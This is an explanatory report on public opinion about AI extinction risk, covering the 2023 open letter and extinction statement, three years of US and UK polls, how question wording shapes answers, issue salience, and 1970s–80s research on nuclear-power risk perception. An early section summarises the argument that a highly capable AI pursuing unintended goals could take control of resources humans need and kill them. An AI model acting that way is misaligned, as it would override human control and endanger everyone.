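# Why expert warnings about AI extinction fail to produce public alarm

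## What the warnings say and what would count as alarm

Since 2023, many leading AI researchers and heads of the companies that build AI systems have publicly warned that AI could kill all humans. Many people accept this warning when polled, but few treat it as urgent. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Of all those polled, 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

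If 27% of voters expect extinction and 25% expect it without ranking AI among their top two priorities, then about 2% expect it and do rank AI that high, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction. The other 4% who rank AI in their top two come from the 73% who do not think extinction likely, a rate of about one in eighteen. Because the percentages are rounded, these two rates are hard to tell apart. Voters who expect AI to end humanity are hardly more likely than other voters to call AI a priority.

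The headline's "don't care" is still stronger than the numbers support. The 25% would include a voter who ranks AI third, behind the cost of living and healthcare. It would also include one who loses sleep over AI but sees nothing a politician could do about it, and one who answered "likely" to a survey question and soon forgot it.

### The warning and the people who give it

The argument behind the warning begins with companies trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly every kind of intellectual work, including AI research. Once AI systems do much of that research, progress could become too fast for people to follow. Developers train these systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and they have no reliable way to ensure that a trained system pursues the goals they intended. A system far more capable than people that pursued other goals could take control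 of what people need to live and kill them, deliberately or as a side effect. In other versions of the argument, the danger starts with a person, for instance someone who uses AI to design a pathogen.

People who warn of extinction from AI differ in how sure they are. In a short statement they signed in 2023, researchers and executives asked only that governments and others treat the risk as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long written on the subject, made a far stronger claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Academic scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found modern machine learning, fall between these positions, as do non-profit groups and forecasters who publish scenarios of the coming years. Company heads warn of a product that they continue to build, which a listener can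 take as a sign of candour or as a reason to think that they cannot really mean it.

There is no earlier case of extinction by AI and no accident rate from which to estimate the risk. The warning rests on reasoning about future AI systems and on the behaviour of current ones. Most people cannot check either, so whether they believe the warning depends largely on whom they trust.

### Belief, worry, priority and action

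People discussing public opinion often conflate four responses to a danger: believing it exists, worrying about it, ranking it above other issues, and acting on it. "Alarm" is best reserved for worry strong enough that people rank the issue high or act on it, so agreeing in a poll that the danger exists doesn't qualify.

Pollsters measure belief by asking how likely extinction is, and small choices in wording affect what the answers mean. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the forecasting group AI Impacts asked how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to cause extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". People who doubt that such AI will ever arrive, or who expect humanity to survive without power, can still give a high number. The Argument's 27% counts people who called extinction likely, which is a stronger claim than that it is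 possible.

Surveys usually measure worry on a scale from "not at all concerned" to "very concerned", but the answers are ambiguous. Asked how concerned they are about the possibility that AI ends the human race, some people report how much the danger troubles them, given how likely they think it is. Others report how bad it would be, and almost everyone thinks it would be very bad. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but that figure may mix the two kinds of answer.

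Political scientists call the priority people give an issue, compared with other issues, its salience. Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, writing for the political science site Good Authority (2024), stress that salience is relative because people have limited time and attention, so when they care more about one issue they may care less about others. Pollsters measure it by asking people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, or to pick or rank issues from a list. One such ranking in spring 2026 placed AI 29th of 39 issues, though Gizmodo reported that AI had also risen more than any other issue. That October, 64% of Americans told the polling centre AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Yet an AP-NORC survey before the November midterm elections found the economy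 and living costs well ahead of AI among voters' concerns, as EconoTimes reported in *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war.

Public action can be measured without surveys, through votes, turnout, petitions, donations, protests and letters to officials. Internet searches are weaker evidence, since they show curiosity and take almost no effort, but Trippenbach and colleagues found that even searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the well-publicised warnings of 2023 and after. People who care deeply about an issue are more likely to contact officials or join a protest, as Good Authority notes, and a small group of them can outweigh a lukewarm majority. Gun control in the United States is the standard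 example. The few voters who put AI first could therefore affect policy even if the public as a whole never becomes alarmed, though researchers disagree about how well people's votes can be predicted from how important they say an issue is.

Opinion and action can even move in opposite directions. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports an experiment that exposed people in several countries to competing political narratives about AI's effects on the economy. Their policy views shifted in line with the narratives, but they became less willing to engage in political mobilisation, and support for the more extreme petitions fell. The experiment concerned automation, not extinction, so the result applies only loosely here, but it does show that a change of opinion is poor evidence that behaviour will change. The Marginal Revolution post *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026)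 makes the same point about social media, which Americans have disliked for ten years without taking any meaningful political action.

### Why a prompted question gives a higher figure

A prompted question names the thing it asks about, while an open one leaves people to come up with it themselves. Pew Research Center's guide to writing questionnaires compares the two using a poll taken after the 2008 US presidential election, which asked people which one issue had mattered most to their vote. When interviewers read out five issues, 58% chose the economy and 8% gave an answer that wasn't on the list. When they offered no list, 35% named the economy and 43% gave an answer that wasn't among the five.

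Listing an issue in a survey can lead more people to choose it, because the list reminds them of it, saves them from finding the words, and leaves out some rival answers. It also signals that the answer is respectable, which may matter a good deal with AI. In the summer of 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years, and estimated from the answers that 9% of the public would mention AI. When the pollster YouGov had included AI on a list a year earlier, about 17% picked it. Climate change fell from 58% when people wrote their own answers to 38% on YouGov's list, probably because most of Rethink's respondents filled all three blanks while YouGov's picked about two items each. AI's higher share on the list is more telling because YouGov's respondents gave fewer answers.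 Rethink Priorities speculates that people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone mentions it, or may think of it but fear looking silly.

Surveys also overstate agreement because some people, more often the less educated and less informed, tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. The order of questions affects answers too. Pew puts open questions about national problems near the start of an interview, because people who have just answered questions on a topic are much more likely to bring it up. If a survey spent ten minutes on AI and then asked for the country's main problem, it would find a good deal of concern about AI, most of it caused by the earlier questions.

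Concern about AI can look much lower when a poll asks an open question. Between 1 and 15 June 2026, almost the same days as The Argument's poll, Gallup asked 1,001 US adults to name the most important problem facing the country. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), 26% named the government or poor leadership and 14% the cost of living. Gallup had no separate heading for AI, and the nearest one, the advancement of computers and technology, drew fewer than one person in 200. Its share was no higher in Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), which surveyed 1,200 adults in July. Some worry about AI may be counted under other headings, such as unemployment. A low share also doesn't mean that few people are concerned, since the environment, pollution and climate change together drew only 1% in June, and surely more than 1% of Americans are concerned about them.

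KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?*, a note from a health policy research group, observes that open-ended questions show what is at the front of people's minds, while closed ones draw out opinions on issues that may not be. Neither kind is right for every purpose, but open-ended questions are the better test of alarm about extinction risk, because it is hard to be alarmed by something that does not come to mind.

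### When an important issue is not the most important problem

Even so, a low count on the open question can mislead. Gallup's wording refers to a problem "facing this country today", and human extinction is neither a national matter nor, so far, a present one. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, shows why this matters. Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist, argues that the standard question mixes two quantities: how important an issue is to a person, and how far it is a problem at the moment. In simplified form,

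important problem = b × |S − Q|

where b is the weight a person gives to the issue (the weights over all issues add up to 1), S is what the person wants, and Q is the policy or outcome the person actually gets. The issue with the largest product is the one that the person names.

Suppose a voter gives AI a weight of 0.5 and prices a weight of 0.2. If the gap between wish and reality is 1 for AI, because nothing terrible has happened yet, and 4 for prices, multiplying weight by gap gives 0.5 for AI and 0.8 for prices. The voter names prices, although AI matters to them more than twice as much. If prices then settle down, the voter may name AI instead, even though their view of AI hasn't changed. Wlezien found signs of both effects in American polls. Between 1973 and 2000, people mentioned the economy more when economic indicators worsened. Mentions of economic and foreign problems also tended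 to move in opposite directions over the whole period from 1945, but when the period is split in half, the trade-off appears only in the earlier half.

The Argument's analysts Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs explain their result in a similar way. They argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters who see no effect of AI in their own lives, and that opinion can move fast once the danger becomes real. Jain's example was the end of the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Polls had shown that ending it was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans. Jain and Yank-Jacobs also note that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most present. The poll did not test this interpretation. It also fits job losses better than extinction, because people cannot experience extinction and then respond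 to it.

*The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) addressed the same measurement problem for the danger that then seemed most likely to end civilisation.

### Four ideas about how people judge danger

Low salience describes where AI ranks among people's concerns but doesn't explain why it ranks there. Research on earlier hazards offers several explanations, in which four ideas recur.

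Dread is the reaction people have to hazards they see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. Psychologists identified it by having people rate many hazards on set scales. Extinction by AI would seem to fit the description exactly.

Familiarity is how well people feel they know a hazard. People tend to worry more about dangers that are new, invisible, delayed or poorly understood than about old ones. AI is hard to classify as familiar or unfamiliar, because the warnings describe an unprecedented catastrophe but people already use chatbots for everyday tasks such as homework.

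Controllability is how far people believe that they, or someone they trust, can prevent the harm. Confidence that engineers or governments will deal with AI could keep people calm. Believing that nobody can stop it might increase dread but still discourage action, because acting would seem pointless.

Social amplification occurs when media, institutions and groups make a risk seem larger to the public than experts judge it to be. They can also make a risk seem smaller, which researchers call attenuation.

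There was little sign of public alarm about AI extinction in June 2026, though one would expect alarm if it depended only on how dreadful a risk is. Either people do not picture AI the way the warnings describe it, or something else suppresses their alarm.

The level of public alarm doesn't show whether the warnings are right. Trippenbach and colleagues, who accept the danger and want the public to demand regulation, attribute the weak response partly to people's wish to avoid reminders of death and their poor grasp of exponential growth. Both may well play a part, but an unbiased person who had studied the arguments and judged extinction very improbable would also leave AI out of a top two. The Trippenbach paper itself cites research in which both experts and the public consider catastrophe from AI unlikely. Mass alarm wouldn't show that the danger was real either, since people have been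 frightened of things that turned out to be fairly safe. Evidence about the danger has to come from how AI systems behave and how well people can control them.

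## The 2023 extinction statement and three years of polls

### The letter and the statement

Two documents from the spring of 2023 turned extinction by AI into a subject for newspapers and pollsters. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and on governments to make them stop if they did not do so quickly. It dealt with propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs as well as nonhuman minds that might one day replace people, so a reader could sign it without much fear of extinction. It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak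 and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Within nine days, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

The second document, which the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May, is a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but no leader of Meta did.

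Executives of major AI companies had not signed the March letter. They could sign the Center for AI Safety's May *Statement on AI Risk* more easily because it gives no probability, date, mechanism or policy, and so committed them to nothing specific. According to its preamble, the statement is short because experts found it hard to voice their worst fears, and the organisers wanted each of them to see how many others shared those fears.

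Headlines differed on who was giving the warning. The centre's headline credited "Top AI Scientists", while *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), from the German broadcaster DW, put executives first. The centre's headline also described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", a stronger claim than the statement, which asked only for comparable priority. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) noted that experts had come together "again" and, within a few paragraphs of the warning, reported the suspicion that it was marketing.

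### What Americans told pollsters

In the most useful series of polls, YouGov asks how concerned people are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on ..." (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). YouGov first asked this twelve days after the March letter and has repeated the question since. MarketingProfs, a trade site, reported the 2024 round, and YouGov (2025) covers two later ones. Rethink Priorities (2023) ran its own surveys before and after the May statement. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked how likely the end of humanity was, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) continues a yearly question about AI in daily life that does not mention extinction.

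| Survey date | Pollster and US sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov, 1,000 citizens | The same, in a redesigned survey | 46% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities, 2,444 adults | Single likeliest cause of human extinction | 4% chose AI |
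| 2–3 June 2023 | Rethink Priorities, 2,407 adults | Percentage chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 15%, mean 26% |
| 20 November 2023 | YouGov, 1,989 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | MarketingProfs on YouGov, 1,110 adults | The same | 36% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | YouGov, 1,112 citizens | The same | 43%, up from 37% in March |
| 23–27 October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov, 1,770 adults | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
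| 18 February–1 March 2026 | YouGov, 2,177 citizens | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | Pew Research Center, 3,488 adults | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited |

Concern on YouGov's question fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, while the warnings continued and AI systems improved a great deal. By June 2025 it had nearly returned to its April 2023 level. The six-point rise that spring is barely larger than chance could produce in samples of about a thousand.

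In Pew's polls, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the warnings followed within months, so it is impossible to separate their effects using yearly figures. Adults under 30 are the exception, with the share rising from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. They may be more worried about work than survival, since 73% of them now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier.

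Since 2023, concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share who were concerned went from 42% to 61% among liberals and from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

Rethink Priorities came closest to measuring the effect of the May statement. It had asked Americans in April how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, and it asked again in June, three days after the statement appeared. The share who worried only a little or not at all fell from 72% to 68%. Rethink Priorities calculated a 52% chance that a random person from the June survey was more worried than a random person from the April one, where 50% would mean no change. Many respondents had probably not yet heard of the statement, so the result rules out little beyond a sudden shock. When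 respondents were shown the statement, 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

### How the question changes the answer

Some people complained that early questions in the first YouGov poll had frightened respondents before they were asked whether they were concerned. One asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and another, about a pause in AI development, quoted the March letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity". For its second poll, YouGov dropped the intelligence question and moved the pause question to the end. The new poll first asked how likely humanity was to die out from any cause, then listed AI with eight other possible causes. It also let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race, and 10% did. The share who were concerned was again 46%, so the earlier questions had not caused the first result.

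Other answers in the same survey make the 46% look less impressive. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would wipe out humanity. Only 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general. That group should include everyone who was concerned about AI ending it, yet it was smaller. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific story more probable than the general event that includes it. Some of the concern recorded in the poll therefore seems to come from naming a cause in the question.

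People's concern about a catastrophe also doesn't always match how likely they think it is. While 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to end humanity, 42% were concerned about it. For AI, 44% thought this at least somewhat likely and 46% were concerned. Believing in a catastrophe without worrying about it is therefore not peculiar to AI, and on this evidence an act of God is a clearer case.

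Rethink Priorities got a very different result when it asked Americans to pick the single most likely cause of extinction. An estimated 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Because respondents could pick only one cause, the 4% does not show that the other 96% dismissed AI. YouGov's respondents could be concerned about several dangers at once, and one in ten were concerned about nine. The 46% therefore does not show that nearly half the country was frightened.

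Poll results also depend on time limits and answer labels. YouGov found that 44% considered extinction by AI likely, but its question set no deadline. Rethink Priorities asked about the next ten years and the next fifty, and estimated that 9% and 22% respectively thought it at least moderately likely. Its scale also had a "slightly likely" option, which YouGov's lacked. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten might therefore choose "somewhat likely" in YouGov's survey and "slightly likely" in the other. Only the YouGov answer would count towards a headline figure for how many people expect extinction.

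In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked people to give the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as a percentage rather than in words. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common was about 1%, while an estimated 13% of people would choose exactly zero. One set of answers can produce such different figures. For example, the ten invented answers 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 87 have a mean of 26, a median of 15 and a most common value of 1. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report either that the average American sees a one-in-four chance of extinction or that the most common view is that it almost certainly won't happen.

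Even the median should be treated with caution. Some people who answer 50 probably mean that they have no idea, and Rethink Priorities doubts that respondents fully understand what different percentages imply. By its own later account, 66% of respondents in its April survey called extinction "not at all likely". The longer time limit may explain part of the change, but it is hard to believe that the public had formed a considered 15% estimate by June. More likely, a percentage scale lets people express a small doubt that they would otherwise round down to "not at all likely".

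Yahoo/YouGov's 53% is the most quoted of the later figures. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reads it as a majority "calmly assenting" to the possible end of the species, but the rest of the survey makes that reading doubtful. Respondents had to call each of five predictions, including extinction, likely or unlikely, with no "not sure" option. Majorities called all five likely. 61% said it was likely that AI will improve but never surpass human intelligence, and 63% said it was likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that people can no longer control it. Since those shares add up to 124%, at least 24% of the sample must have called both predictions likely, although the two are hard to reconcile.

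The same people had just been asked about AI's overall effect on humanity, in a question that, unlike this one, included a "not sure" option. There, 47% expected the effect to be mostly negative. Since 53% then said that AI would probably destroy humanity, some of that 53% must have just described its effect as mixed or positive, or said they were not sure. For many respondents, "somewhat likely" seems to be a polite way of saying that extinction is conceivable. The 20% who answered "very likely" are a safer estimate of how many really expect it, though some of them may be agreeing out of habit too.

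More people say harm is likely when the question describes a less severe harm and includes a condition. In the same month, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. That is two and a half times the share who told Yahoo/YouGov that destruction was very likely, but people could give this answer because they expect mass unemployment, or while fully expecting companies to adopt the safeguards.

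How a pollster describes AI can also affect the answers. Monmouth University's poll of January 2023 described it as computers that can think for themselves, and just 9% expected more good than harm. Three months later Rethink Priorities got 48% with a similar question and a finer scale. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, also found that the balance of hope and concern varies from one survey to the next. But wording made little difference to support for the proposed pause. YouGov's second survey found 57% to 61% in favour whether the question gave no arguments, the letter's arguments or both sides. Rethink Priorities, with a more neutral text, found 51%. People's opinions on AI policy seem firmer than their expectations of AI's effects.

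### AI against other dangers and other issues

When YouGov ranked its nine causes of extinction by concern, AI came fifth. Nuclear weapons and world war each worried 66% of people, a pandemic 53% and climate change 52%. AI came seventh on likelihood, ahead of only infertility and aliens. The four dangers that ranked above AI on concern have all killed people or damaged their surroundings within living memory, or at least have long been in the news. Asteroids ranked below AI on concern but above it on likelihood, which is odd because astronomers can estimate the rate of large impacts, and it is very low.

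Americans also worry less about extinction than about other harms they associate with technology. In early 2026, YouGov found that 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, but only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Even the 41% may overstate concern about AI, since "a technology" could also mean nuclear weapons or an engineered virus.

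The contrast is sharper when people weigh AI against other political issues. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March 2026 that 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026), which uses an open-ended question about the country's main problem, found that 1% or less named the advancement of computers and technology in every month from April to August.

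Petitions are a rough measure of action, though signing one takes only a minute. In September 2025, the Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 letter with a Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on AI far beyond human ability until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. It has drawn 134,015 signatures, more than four times the letter's total. If every signatory were an American adult, they would make up about one in two thousand of the country's adults.

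Rethink Priorities found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to worry about it daily. Belief in extinction was less strongly linked to daily worry. Its researchers suggest this is because people can picture losing a job and think about how they would adapt. They also acknowledge that the question about harm and good may capture every kind of complaint about AI.

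### Who is giving the warning

People who judge the warning by who gives it soon find that the experts disagree. The risk estimates that Rethink Priorities cites in its June 2023 report range from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and 3% for the philosopher Will MacAskill to more than 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. The report also cites a survey of AI researchers with a median estimate of about 5 to 10%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, has repeatedly dismissed the danger. A newspaper reader who learns that two of the three winners fear the work they were honoured for, and that the third does not, has good reason to suspend judgement.

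Critics gave the public other grounds for doubt. The March letter's first footnote cites a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues on the harms of language models. These researchers objected publicly that hypothetical future minds were distracting people from harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and reproducing prejudice. The Los Angeles Times quoted its columnist Brian Merchant, who argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served Altman's marketing, because a product that might end the world must be powerful. It also reported the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's suspicion that executives wanted regulation so that they could have a say in writing the rules, as social media companies had done. Musk added to the doubt, because reports that he was backing a competitor to ChatGPT appeared soon after he signed a letter asking for a pause.

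In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich asked people to rate the risks and benefits of a range of hazards, how much they knew about each, and how far they trusted the authorities in charge of it. When people knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities saw lower risks and greater benefits, but trust made no significant difference when people knew the hazard well. These findings are correlational, so a general liking for a technology could explain both the trust and the low rating of risk.

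AI seems to be a poorly understood hazard, as 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they knew just some or hardly anything about it. But trust in authorities cannot easily explain why people are calm. In the same poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and only 22% of Americans told YouGov they trusted politicians to use technology responsibly. Siegrist and Cvetkovich's findings suggest that such distrust should go with a stronger sense of danger.

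The company heads who warn about the dangers of AI are also the people managing those dangers, so trust in them can both raise and reduce alarm. Someone who trusts Altman may believe that the danger is real and that he will deal with it. Someone who distrusts him may dismiss the warning as salesmanship while doubting that he will keep the product safe. Neither has a straightforward reason for alarm, unless the second listens to a scientist who doesn't run a company.

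Party differences provide a rough check on how much trust in experts matters. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, though AI itself was not a polarised issue. If people took their view of extinction mainly from scientists, their concern about it should also have differed by party, but in 2023 it barely did. A 17-point gap has since opened between liberals and conservatives, which could reflect trust in scientists but could equally reflect dislike of technology companies or of a government friendly to them.

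### Are people right to discount the warning?

Some of the public's calm may be sound judgement. People with an interest in a claim tend to make it whether or not it is true, so a sensible listener gives it less weight. Probability theory makes the idea exact:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that company heads would have an 80% chance of signing the statement if AI were dangerous and a 40% chance if it were not, since signing makes their product sound powerful and may please regulators. Their signing doubles the odds to 2 to 19, which raises the listener's estimate to about 10%. If a scientist with nothing to sell had the same 80% chance of signing if the danger were real but only an 8% chance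 if it were not, that signature would multiply the original odds by 10 and raise the estimate to about 34%. These numbers are invented, but they show that how much a listener discounts the warning should depend on who signed it. Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, deserves a smaller discount than Altman. So do the pandemic and nuclear scientists, although their expertise is in other fields. A listener also can't multiply the odds again for each of several hundred names, because the signatories had read the same arguments and each other's work.

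The same reasoning weakens the most common complaint, that people who believed in the danger would stop building. An executive who believes in it may keep building anyway, thinking that rivals will carry on regardless and that a careful company should stay in front. An executive who doesn't believe in it will also keep building. If both are about equally likely to continue, the fact that they do is little evidence of what they believe. The March letter described laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race", and the signatories of both documents asked for collective action, as one would expect from people who think that stopping alone is useless. But that belief is also convenient for anyone who wants to keep building, and outsiders have no good way to test whether it is sincere. Company leaders who deny the danger also have products to sell, so listeners who discount warnings for self-interest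 should discount denials too.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, responded to the charge of distraction in the press release. He said that societies have to deal with present harms such as misinformation and also prepare for later ones, and pointed out that pandemics had not been a public concern before COVID-19. His response answers the claim that extinction is not worth discussing, but it does not settle how much attention and money each problem should get, which was a large part of what the critics cared about.

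Who delivers a warning may matter less than people in this debate assume. In YouGov's randomised test of its pause question, support was four points higher when the question cited more than 1,000 technology leaders and their fears, and one point lower than that when it also included the critics' reply. Both differences were small, and with some 330 people in each group, differences of less than about seven points could be chance. The experiment measured support for a pause, though, which people may well favour for reasons unrelated to extinction.

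Knowing more about AI does not seem to make people dismiss the warning either. In the 2024 round that MarketingProfs reported, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. These people rated their own knowledge, and they may include enthusiasts who have read a lot from one side. Still, if the public were calm because informed people had seen through the warning, the people who said they knew a great deal should be less concerned than the public, not more.

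Reasonable discounting best fits the many people who answered zero or 1% in June 2023. Those who answered 1% would still need another reason to ignore the subject, because a 1% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. They could answer that by 1% they only meant "hardly any", and that multiplying tiny chances by enormous losses would make alien invasion a priority too. That is a fair reply from someone who puts the risk at 1%, but a poor one from someone who puts it at 15%. It doesn't apply to the quarter of voters who told The Argument that AI would probably cause human extinction and then put two other issues first, because they had heard the warning, or reached the same conclusion themselves, and had not discounted it.

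## Nuclear power and the measurement of dread

### A frightened public and calm experts

In the 1970s nuclear power presented the opposite puzzle to AI, because most of the people who knew the technology best thought it safe and much of the public did not believe them. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that opponents had caused costly delays to new American plants and political turmoil in several European countries even before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Opponents told the three psychologists that they expected a serious reactor accident within their lifetime that would kill hundreds of thousands or even millions of people. The industry considered a major accident extremely unlikely and expected several layers of safety systems to limit the damage.

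Most American scientists still considered nuclear plants safe after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. In a 1987 survey of 500 randomly chosen American scientists, 72% rated the plants' safety at 5 or more on a seven-point scale, according to *The Scientific Consensus on Nuclear Power Plant Safety One Year After Chernobyl* by the polling consultant Ann Bisconti (2021).

Slovic (2012) points out in *The perception gap* that the public sees nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks but worries much less about medical X-rays and natural radon gas, so a general fear of radiation cannot explain the reaction to nuclear power. Most radiation experts rate nuclear power and waste as less risky than the public does, and X-rays and radon as more risky. In 1980, Slovic and two colleagues had suggested that people connect reactors with nuclear weapons and so think of reactors as uncontrollable and catastrophic,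 unlike hospital X-ray machines.

Some technical experts wanted to educate the public about the "real" risks. Slovic and colleagues doubted that this would work, partly because the facts were in dispute. The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had calculated the odds of various accidents, but an official review three years later concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty. Explaining the risks could also backfire. People tend to judge an event likely if they can easily imagine or remember it, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. An engineer who lists the improbable ways nuclear waste could escape from a salt bed may leave the audience thinking that more can go wrong than they had assumed.

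By the same reasoning, three years of public discussion of extinction by AI should have made it seem more likely and more worrying, but YouGov's polls show no lasting rise. Perhaps people find it harder to imagine how AI would kill everyone than how a reactor would leak.

### The 1978 study

Researchers had first tried to infer which risks people find acceptable from the risks they already tolerated. In 1969 Chauncey Starr assumed that society had, by trial and error, reached a roughly right balance between the risks and benefits of each activity, so accident and economic data would reveal the acceptable level of risk. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Starr found that acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk. He also found that people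 accepted about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary hazards with the same benefit, such as food preservatives. But Starr's method depended on the assumption that society had struck the right balance, which opponents of nuclear power disputed.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on set scales, then looked for the pattern behind the ratings. This approach became the psychometric paradigm. Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation whose members they described as generally liberal and environmentally minded. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with almost the same instructions in *What makes risk acceptable*.

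Participants first rated 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Some rated only the risk of dying and others only the benefit to society. They ranked the items, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an activity that seemed twice as risky as the safest one got 20.

Everyone then said whether each activity's risk was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. Dividing the perceived risk by this factor gives the acceptable risk. If an activity scores 100 and people want it to be twice as safe, its acceptable risk is 50. In 1978, half of all judgements were that an activity should be safer, 40% that its risk was about right and 10% that it could be riskier. Perceived risk was only weakly related to perceived benefit, but acceptable risk was somewhat higher for more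 beneficial activities, as Starr had claimed.

Finally, participants rated every activity on nine seven-point scales. The table gives the scales, with the average ratings of nuclear power and X-rays that Fox-Glassman and Weber collected in 2013.

| Characteristic | A rating of 1 means | A rating of 7 means | Nuclear power | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Voluntary | Involuntary | 5.08 | 3.86 |
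| Timing of harm | Immediate | Delayed | 4.39 | 5.74 |
| Knowledge among those exposed | Known precisely | Not known | 3.59 | 3.89 |
| Knowledge in science | Known precisely | Not known | 2.47 | 2.32 |
| Control through skill or care | Uncontrollable | Controllable | 2.19 | 3.52 |
| Newness | New | Old | 3.73 | 4.90 |
| Number killed at once | One at a time | Large numbers | 5.97 | 2.01 |
| Gut reaction | Common, calmly accepted | Dreaded | 5.28 | 2.49 |
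| Severity of a mishap | Certain not to be fatal | Certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 3.19 |

People thought the two technologies were about equally well understood. The two differed most in how many people an accident could kill at once, followed by how much dread they evoke and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

### How nine scales become two dimensions

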